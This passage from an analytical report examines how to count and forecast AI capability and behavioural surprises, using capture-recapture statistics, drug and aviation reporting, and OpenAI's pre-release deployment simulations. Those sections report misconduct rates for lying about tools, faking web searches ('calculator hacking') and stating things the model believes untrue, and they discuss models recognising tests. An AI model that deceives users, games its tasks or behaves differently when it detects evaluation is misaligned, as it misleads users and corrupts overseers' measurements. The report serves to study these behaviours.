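The overlap method assumes that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption is doubtful for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, which Mengesha and colleagues think probably draw on many of the same sources.

Suppose there are 100 surprises of each kind, and newspapers cover 80 of the behavioral ones and 20 of the capability ones. Two databases each pick up a random half of what the newspapers cover:

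| | Behavioral | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 |
| Covered by newspapers | 80 | 20 |
| On each list | 40 | 10 |
| On both lists | 20 | 5 |
| Estimated total | 79 | 19 |

The formula estimates only how many surprises newspapers covered, because surprises they didn't cover could not appear on either list. Its totals are too low for both kinds, and behavioral surprises seem four times as common as capability surprises even though the two are equally common.

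Lists that cover mostly different cases produce the opposite error, an overestimate. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes two lists that mostly cover different regions. A person has a 50% chance of being on either list, but someone on the second list has only an 18% chance of being on the first. In a population of 1,000, each list would have 500 people and 90 people would be on both, so Chapman's formula would give about 2,757.

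Those numbers would arise if one list included 90% of the people in region A and 10% of those in an equally large region B, and the other list did the reverse. Applying the formula separately to each region would then give about 499 people in each, which is almost exactly right. Someone counting AI surprises could similarly separate those that are easy to demonstrate from those that are hard to demonstrate. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) groups incidents this way and estimates both the missing deaths and the missing incidents. But splitting the cases helps only if the person counting knows what makes the lists differ.

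There is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while shutting down parts of the logging system, then estimated how many actions the logs had missed. A complete record, hidden from the estimator, gave the true number. The 95% interval contained it in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of problems with their integrity. Counting all of those as failures would lower the figure to 90%.)

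The method also failed in a way that a compiler would have had no reason to suspect from the result alone. In simulations, Theodoro made losses a fifth more likely for actions that could not appear in one of the three records. The interval was then barely wider than before but contained the true value only 19% of the time.

In the runs with real losses, the interval rarely contained the truth without a different kind of record, the state in which the agents left the system. With only the two ordinary logs, it contained the truth in 10 of the 277 runs. For AI surprises, this suggests pairing a news-based list with one that doesn't depend on the news, such as a list from systematic re-tests or a search of developers' logs.

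More sophisticated statistics still require an assumption about the missing cases. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that models fitting the recorded cases equally well can produce arbitrarily different totals, and it advises publishing no estimate if no suitable assumption is available. That is probably the right policy for a total based only on the two databases that draw on news reports, though their overlap could still give a rough minimum if the entries are genuine and properly matched.

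### What medicine and aviation have learned

Drug regulators and aviation authorities have collected voluntary reports for decades, and they are cautious about counting them. The FDA, the US drug regulator, receives reports of suspected side effects from companies, health workers and patients. It warns that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often side effects occur. Some reports are duplicates, and a report doesn't show that the drug caused the problem.

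People also report some problems more readily than others. According to FDA slides, publicity and how long a drug has been on the market influence reporting. In an article by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, FDA officials say that lawsuits bring in a disproportionate number of reports about particular drugs and side effects.

The FDA moved its adverse event reports to a new database in March 2026 and kept the warnings about their use. According to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, users must acknowledge that the data alone cannot establish event rates, show how rates change over time, or compare rates between products. Similarly, a public list of AI surprises cannot by itself show whether capability surprises occur more often than behavioral ones.

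The effect of publicity on reporting varies a lot. France's national database had no reports linking the drug pergolide to heart valve disease before a safety alert, and 63 afterwards. But in a US study of 100 drugs, reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and after 25 sham alerts, which the researchers had added for comparison. A compiler therefore shouldn't assume that every news story greatly increases reports, or apply one standard correction for publicity.

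Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers limited immunity from penalties to those who report within ten days. This encourages reporting, especially for pilots who have broken a rule. A similar scheme for AI developers would probably bring in more reports of misconduct but few extra reports of harmless capability surprises.

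Voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. Less than 20% of submitted reports enter the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, so it is even more selective. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The pandemic grounded many flights that year, so the drop is not evidence that flying became safer.

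Both agencies collect the reports anyway because they are good for finding hazards. A single report can prevent an accident even if nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided hitting a mountain near Washington and reported the near miss to their company, which warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and everyone on board died.

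Researchers can sometimes estimate the reporting probability from an outside source. For drug side effects with known expected rates, *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) divided the number of reported side effects by estimates of how much people used the drugs. A compiler of AI surprises could similarly run an audit that finds cases without relying on publicity, then check how many were already on the public list.

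Suppose an audit finds 20 surprises of each kind, and 12 of the behavioral ones and 2 of the capability ones were already on the list. The estimated reporting probabilities are 60% for behavioral surprises and 10% for capability surprises. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 36% to 81% and 1.2% to 32% respectively.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

A compiler who knows only a range for the reporting probability should publish a range for the total. If the public list has 30 behavioral and 10 capability surprises, dividing by the ends of the ranges from the audit gives

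| | Recorded | Reporting probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 30 | 36% to 81% | 37 to 83 |
| Capability | 10 | 1.2% to 32% | 32 to about 800 |

The ranges overlap, so this audit does not show which kind of surprise is more common, although a larger capability total looks more likely. The upper limit of 800 depends almost entirely on how low the probability of reporting a capability surprise could be, and if it could be zero, there would be no upper limit.

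The compiler should also publish the reporting ratio at which the result would reverse, which is three for this list. Several smaller biases can together reach that ratio because their effects multiply. If behavioral surprises are twice as likely to be on the list so far because they surface faster, and another 1.6 times as likely because of publicity, the combined ratio is 3.2 and the order reverses.

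With only 40 cases, chance affects the reversal point too. A rough 95% range for the underlying ratio of recorded cases is

3 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/10))

or about 1.5 to 6.1. A compiler who publishes only the "three" makes the result look more precise than it is.

When the number of opportunities is known, a compiler can calculate bounds without guessing any reporting probability. The economist Charles Manski set out this approach in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The idea is to fill in the missing results first with the lowest possible values and then with the highest. The earlier invented tally of developers' claims shows how this works:

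| | Behavior | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 400 | 2,000 |
| Claims tested | 300 | 200 |
| Claims found wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Error rate if every untested claim is right | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Error rate if every untested claim is wrong | 32.5% | 91.5% |

If the tests were accurate, the true rates must lie between the last two rows. The gap between those rows equals the share of untested claims, which is 25% for behavior and 90% for capability.

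If people mostly test the claims they doubt, which is a reasonable assumption, untested claims should be wrong no more often than tested ones. This narrows the behavioral rate to between 7.5% and 10%, and the capability rate to between 1.5% and 15%. These ranges still overlap, but the error rate among untested capability claims could settle which is higher. Developers are worse at judging capability if more than about 9.4% of those claims are wrong, and worse at judging behavior if fewer than about 6.7% are. A random sample of the claims could be used to estimate that error rate. If 4 of 200 were wrong, for instance, the 95% upper limit would be about 5%, which would favor the view that developers misjudge behavior more often.

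### Why the E-value gives the wrong threshold

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds on AI incident data, along with a measure called the E-value. For an observed risk ratio RR, meaning that one group has RR times the risk of another, the E-value is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the whole ratio. A confounder is a third factor linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, if coffee drinkers have more heart disease, the reason might be that more of them smoke. The E-value is how strongly smoking would have to be linked to both coffee drinking and heart disease to explain the whole difference.

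If behavioral surprises are three times as likely to be reported as capability surprises, that alone can explain a list with three times as many of them, because the kind of surprise directly affects whether a case gets onto the list. The E-value for a ratio of 3 is higher, at 3 + √6, or about 5.4, but it measures how strong a third factor would have to be, and no third factor is needed here. Using 5.4 would make the result look much more robust than it is.

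In *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (2019), Louisa Smith and Tyler VanderWeele derived a separate form for selection bias, which is useful when an unmeasured factor influences which people or cases enter a study. For a simple comparison of two counts, the ratio of reporting probabilities already gives the exact threshold.

### When biases cancel

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel when the same method compares two periods. This is right for a trend within one kind of surprise. If a list always catches the share r of behavioral surprises, then

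recorded in year 2 ÷ recorded in year 1 = (true number in year 2 × r) ÷ (true number in year 1 × r)

and r drops out. But if r is 60% for behavioral surprises and 10% for capability surprises, dividing one count by the other leaves a factor of 6, however stable the two percentages are. Here is an invented example with those percentages in both years:

| | True, year 1 | Recorded, year 1 | True, year 2 | Recorded, year 2 |
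|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 50 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Capability | 100 | 10 | 200 | 20 |

The list correctly shows that capability surprises grew faster, doubling while behavioral surprises rose by half. But it includes more behavioral surprises than capability surprises in both years, when capability surprises were actually at least twice as common.

Even the trends are right only if reporting is stable. Mengesha and colleagues assume a fixed measurement protocol, which keeps the compiler's search the same, but public interest can still grow. If publicity raised the probability of reporting a behavioral surprise from 60% to 90%, 50 surprises in each year would appear as 30 and then 45, exactly like the real increase in the table. Because AI use and news coverage are changing so quickly, the safer default for AI lists is to follow the FDA, which does not use its reports alone to establish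 trends.

A change in the mix of surprises can also distort a trend. Suppose a list always includes 80% of the surprising abilities that are easy to demonstrate and 5% of those that are hard to demonstrate. In the first year there are 60 easy ones and 40 hard ones, so the list includes 48 + 2 = 50. In the second year there are 20 easy ones and 80 hard ones, so it includes 16 + 4 = 20. The recorded number has fallen by 60%, although the true number is still 100.

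Late reports also distort trends, but the compiler can avoid most of this distortion by comparing models at the same age, for example by counting only surprises that were reported within six months of release. To check whether reporting has been stable, the compiler can repeat the same kind of audit every year and see whether the share of the audit's cases already on the public list has changed.

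## Making forecasts before release and scoring them afterwards

All these corrections try to recover cases that nobody reported. Someone compiling a count can avoid much of this problem by starting from predictions instead of surprises. Suppose a developer writes 100 forecasts about a model before release and gives them to a third party so the developer can't change them. On a fixed date, somebody measures all 100 outcomes. If 12 forecasts are wrong, the error rate is 12%.

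The list of forecasts is the denominator, and each one records what was expected and when. Someone measures every outcome, so a wrong forecast is counted whether or not it makes the news. The 88 correct forecasts also stay in the record, whereas an incident database would have left them out. Every model can be given the same follow-up period, so the newest ones don't look better than they are.

This design can't catch a surprise that nobody thought to forecast. Finding these "unaddressed" cases takes a separate search.

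### How OpenAI simulated a release

OpenAI has tried this for behavior. Williams and colleagues forecast misconduct by replaying old conversations with a new model:

1. They took a random sample of conversations with the model then in use and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody was tracking yet.
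4. The researchers fixed the instructions for an AI grader, which measured how often each tracked kind of misconduct occurred in the replies. That rate was the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader applied the same instructions to real conversations with the new model.

The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misconduct. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5 was the starting point, so there were 60 forecasts, one for each kind of misconduct in each of the three later releases.

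OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and describes its GPT-5.4 predictions simply as pre-registered. The researchers did register forecasts for GPT-5.4 in early March, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already public.

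Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the researchers could not have fitted the new forecasts to them. But a strict count of pre-release expectations would have to use the March versions. The registration also made later corrections visible. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the forecasts they were using for comparison, and fixing them made their own method look worse.

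### How good the forecasts were

Across the three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast was therefore about 15 or 7. Here are the five largest misses for GPT-5.4 and the three closest forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misconduct | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Forecast off by a factor of |
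|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Supporting extremist causes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Helping with nonviolent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
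| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. The worst miss was for what the researchers call calculator hacking. The forecast was far below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate was more than three times as high.

If a surprise is a miss by more than a factor of 2, then five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts count as surprises. If the threshold is a factor of 3, three do. All five underestimated how much the released model would misbehave.

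A forecast also needs a simple baseline for comparison, because a forecaster can look skillful when little is changing. The obvious baseline is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. Simulation beat this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misconduct, but neither simulation (p = 0.66) nor the March forecasts (p = 0.64) did significantly better overall.

The overall result depends on how the researchers scored the forecasts. For a forecast rate p and a measured rate k, the penalty was

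−[k × ln(p) + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

which gives much more weight to common behavior than to rare behavior. The forecast for untrue statements was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but it added more to the total penalty than the 21-fold miss did. Without that one category, simulation would have had the better average. Counting misses by more than a factor of 2 also slightly favors simulation, with 5 against 7 for the no-change assumption. The fairest reading is that the two did about equally well on GPT-5.4. Simulation was better at spotting large changes and worse when little had changed.

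When the real rate of a kind of misconduct changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use conversations that led earlier models to misbehave, and they cover only nine of the kinds of misconduct. On the 13 changes of this size that both methods could predict, simulation got 12 right and the usual tests got 7. Three of the usual tests' six failures were ties, because those tests found no extremist content for any model. Without those three changes, simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the usual tests got 7 out of 10.

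However, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much. Of all 27 changes that both methods could predict, whatever their size, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 20 and the usual tests for 16. This smaller advantage is closer to what a developer could expect when deciding whether to release a model.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers checked this by simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so the users' messages were not out of date. They estimated that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they think was the main problem, so later forecasts may be more accurate.

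### New kinds of misconduct

Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT across these releases, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. Their audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about.

An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of behavior. The researchers calculated that any behavior occurring in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in their sample of 700,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit always detects a behavior that appears ten times, but one success isn't enough to establish that.

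The audit also looked only for misalignment. It would not have counted ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which grew over the same series of models but was harmless. Anyone counting behavioral surprises under the broader definition would need an audit that flags any unexpected change in behavior, including pleasant ones.

### Do models recognize the tests?

Replaying real conversations also helps address the concern that models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. OpenAI notes elsewhere that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

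Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of another copy's work came from a test or from real use. In every group of ordinary tests, it labeled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

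A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test cases, depending on the type of test, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of alignment test cases and 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated conversations, the rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

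In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models acting as agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognized a test. A developer who had used the test results as a forecast would have predicted too much misconduct.

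Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their performance. Telling them the test's purpose improved it substantially, and giving them a false purpose made it substantially worse. The gap was largest for models that often guessed the purpose wrong. This suggests that evaluators should record what a model thinks a test is about as well as whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Test results can also err in either direction, so forecasters can't correct for test recognition by always raising their forecasts of misconduct.

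### What the simulation leaves out

The method covers only part of what OpenAI's models do. The researchers used conversations from ChatGPT users who let the company train on their data. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, programming agents, access through other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. They also simulated only one reply per conversation. This part of the study could not have covered the incidents of summer 2026, which involved agents working through long tasks.

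Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' programming work, another model simulated the tools' responses. When that model had little information, a judge shown one real and one simulated record mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave it the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With this set-up, they forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A reviewer with access to the later records could check that forecast.

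Simulations run before release can't reliably measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations.

A forecast can also look accurate because the grader misses the same share of cases before and after release. Suppose a model deceives users in 20 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of these cases both times. The forecast and the measured rate are both 10 per 100,000, so the forecast looks perfect although the true rate is twice as high. Detection in several categories also depends on reading the model's reasoning, which works only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing.

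OpenAI supplied the model, the conversations and the grader. Outsiders usually can't repeat the work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers can rarely share private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. With these, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts correctly identified which would behave better. This is better than guessing, but too inaccurate to settle most disputes about a particular forecast.

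Companies could also let outside researchers check the graders behind a forecast. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to give similar access to staff from Transluce, a research organization, who will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well its internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Users change too. The researchers found that the rate of a typical kind of misconduct varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They measured GPT-5.4 only from about one to three weeks after release. A forecast therefore has to specify the period it covers, since a forecast that is accurate at first could be wrong six months later.

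### Predicting benchmark scores

The equivalent for capabilities would be to forecast the most that a determined team could get out of a model, and then have a team try. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) does something easier by predicting scores on standard benchmarks.

They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which left more than three quarters of the table empty. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, and two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on benchmarks that the models had in common. Their method uses this pattern to fill in the gaps. After rescaling the scores, it predicts

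score = overall level + model effect + benchmark effect + (u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂)

where u₁ and u₂ describe the model's particular strengths, and v₁ and v₂ describe how much the benchmark rewards them. A model that is unusually good at mathematics, for instance, would get a higher prediction on a benchmark that rewards mathematics.

To imitate forecasting, they took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only data on models released earlier, plus a few of its own scores:

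| Scores revealed for the new model | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The method needs some test results from the new model, which a developer has before release. The forecasts were retrospective, since all 27 models were already public. Part of the improvement arises because the pooled error counts the revealed scores as perfect predictions. If a model has 25 known scores and 10 are revealed, 10 of the 25 errors are zero by definition, so the median error is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors.

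Published benchmark scores come from tests with particular prompts, tools and budgets, so a method based on them predicts what a similar test would show, not the most that a model can do. A forecast of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench would have matched the first test's result but badly underestimated the model's ability. If testers stop too early on every model, the method will predict scores that are too low.

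The method is also weakest where surprises are most likely. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that it cannot make reliable predictions for a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike any earlier model's. An unexpected jump in one skill, with everything else unchanged, is such a pattern.

These errors can't be compared directly with OpenAI's to decide whether capability or behavior is easier to forecast, because the answer depends on the unit. The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking was a difference of 0.03 percentage points, far smaller than the 4.83 points above. The behavioral forecasts therefore look almost perfect in percentage points but much worse than the benchmark forecasts when errors are expressed as ratios. Forecasting both as ranges with a 90% chance of containing the result would put them on the same scale. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method can produce such ranges, but OpenAI's main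 forecasts were single numbers.

### A fair paired study

To settle the comparison, a study would first specify which developers and what period it covers, for example all general-purpose models that ten named companies release in 2027. Fixing the list in advance prevents anyone from choosing models because they later became famous. A company that drops out should stay on the published list, marked as withdrawn.

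For each model, the developer would write forecasts in pairs, one about capability and one about behavior. An outside panel should choose the subjects, because a developer could otherwise pick things it is already sure of. Each forecast would be a 90% range. A pair might look like this:

- An outside team with $50,000 and six months will get the model to complete between 20% and 45% of a set of accounting tasks.
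- Over the same six months, the model will tell users it has finished an unfinished job in between 50 and 200 of every 100,000 replies.

A developer could avoid being wrong by making its ranges enormous. The usual remedy is to score each 90% range by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the result fell outside it. Lower scores are better. If the model completes 40% of the accounting tasks, the forecast of 20% to 45% scores 25, and a useless forecast of 0% to 100% scores 100. For rare behavior, the same score works on a logarithmic scale. The study should publish these scores next to the number of misses, because similar miss rates for capability and behavioral forecasts would mean little if the behavioral ranges were ten times as wide.

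The developer must submit its forecasts to an independent registry before releasing the model to the public. If it improves its forecasting method a month later, the new forecasts can go in a separate column.

Both kinds of forecast also need to be checked equally thoroughly. Giving each the same money and expert time helps, but with equal budgets, searchers might still find 90% of wrong behavioral forecasts and only 60% of wrong capability forecasts. To measure this difference, the organizers could train some models to have a hidden skill and others to have a hidden bad habit, mix them in with the real ones, and see what share of each the searchers find. The searchers would need access to real conversations to check behavioral forecasts, and the developer would have to keep old models available for re-tests.

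The follow-up should be equally long for every model, perhaps 24 months, because abilities can take most of a year or longer to be discovered. Re-tests at the end should distinguish abilities that were missed from those added later. Rates of behavior can change over the period, so they need to be measured several times.

Scorers can't avoid seeing whether a case concerns capability or behavior, but they don't need to know which kind the organizers expect to produce more surprises, what the tally is so far, or which company made the model. Forecasts given as numerical ranges leave scorers little to decide in most cases. Their judgment would matter more for surprises that no forecast addressed. The study should search for these with equal effort in both categories and report them separately.

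Finally, the organizers should commit to publishing their results even if they find no difference. Williams and colleagues set a good example by reporting that their method did not beat the no-change assumption. If only studies with striking results appeared, the published studies would be unrepresentative, like the lists of surprises.

### How many surprises would be enough?

Suppose that the study tests equal numbers of both kinds of claim and finds eight surprises, six of them behavioral. That looks like a clear lead, but if the two kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur with probability

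2 × (28 + 8 + 1) ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 0.29

where 28, 8 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get six, seven and eight behavioral surprises out of eight. Even seven out of eight gives a p-value of 0.07. With so few cases, only a clean sweep would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

The number of surprises needed depends on how lopsided the truth is. The table uses a standard approximation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at that threshold, and assumes that 10% of all claims prove wrong:

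| True split of surprises | Surprises needed | Claims to test |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 75 to 25 | 29 | 290 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 | 470 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | 1,940 |

In a 75-to-25 split, one kind of claim is wrong 15% of the time and the other 5%. An exact calculation for that row gives 30 surprises instead of 29, and at least 21 of them would have to be of the same kind. With ten pairs of claims per model, 290 claims would take about 15 models. That is feasible if several large developers take part, but detecting a 60-to-40 split would take 97 models.

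These figures assume that the surprises are independent, which they often won't be. One flaw in training can make several claims about the same model wrong. If each model with any surprises has m of them, and the correlation between their types is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With three surprises per model and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, which raises the 29 surprises to about 47. Models from one developer may also share flaws, so 15 models from five companies are better evidence than 15 from one.

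Collecting more cases reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of unequal searching. If the two kinds of surprise were equally common but searchers found 90% of the behavioral ones and 60% of the capability ones, 60% of the recorded surprises would be behavioral and 40% would be capability surprises. With 194 recorded surprises, there would be an 80% chance that this false difference was statistically significant. With 29, it probably would not be. The planted cases therefore matter more in larger studies.

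If the study covered every release in 2027, the last follow-up would end in December 2029. The organizers would be under pressure to publish a tally before then, but an early tally would overrepresent whichever kind of surprise is discovered faster.
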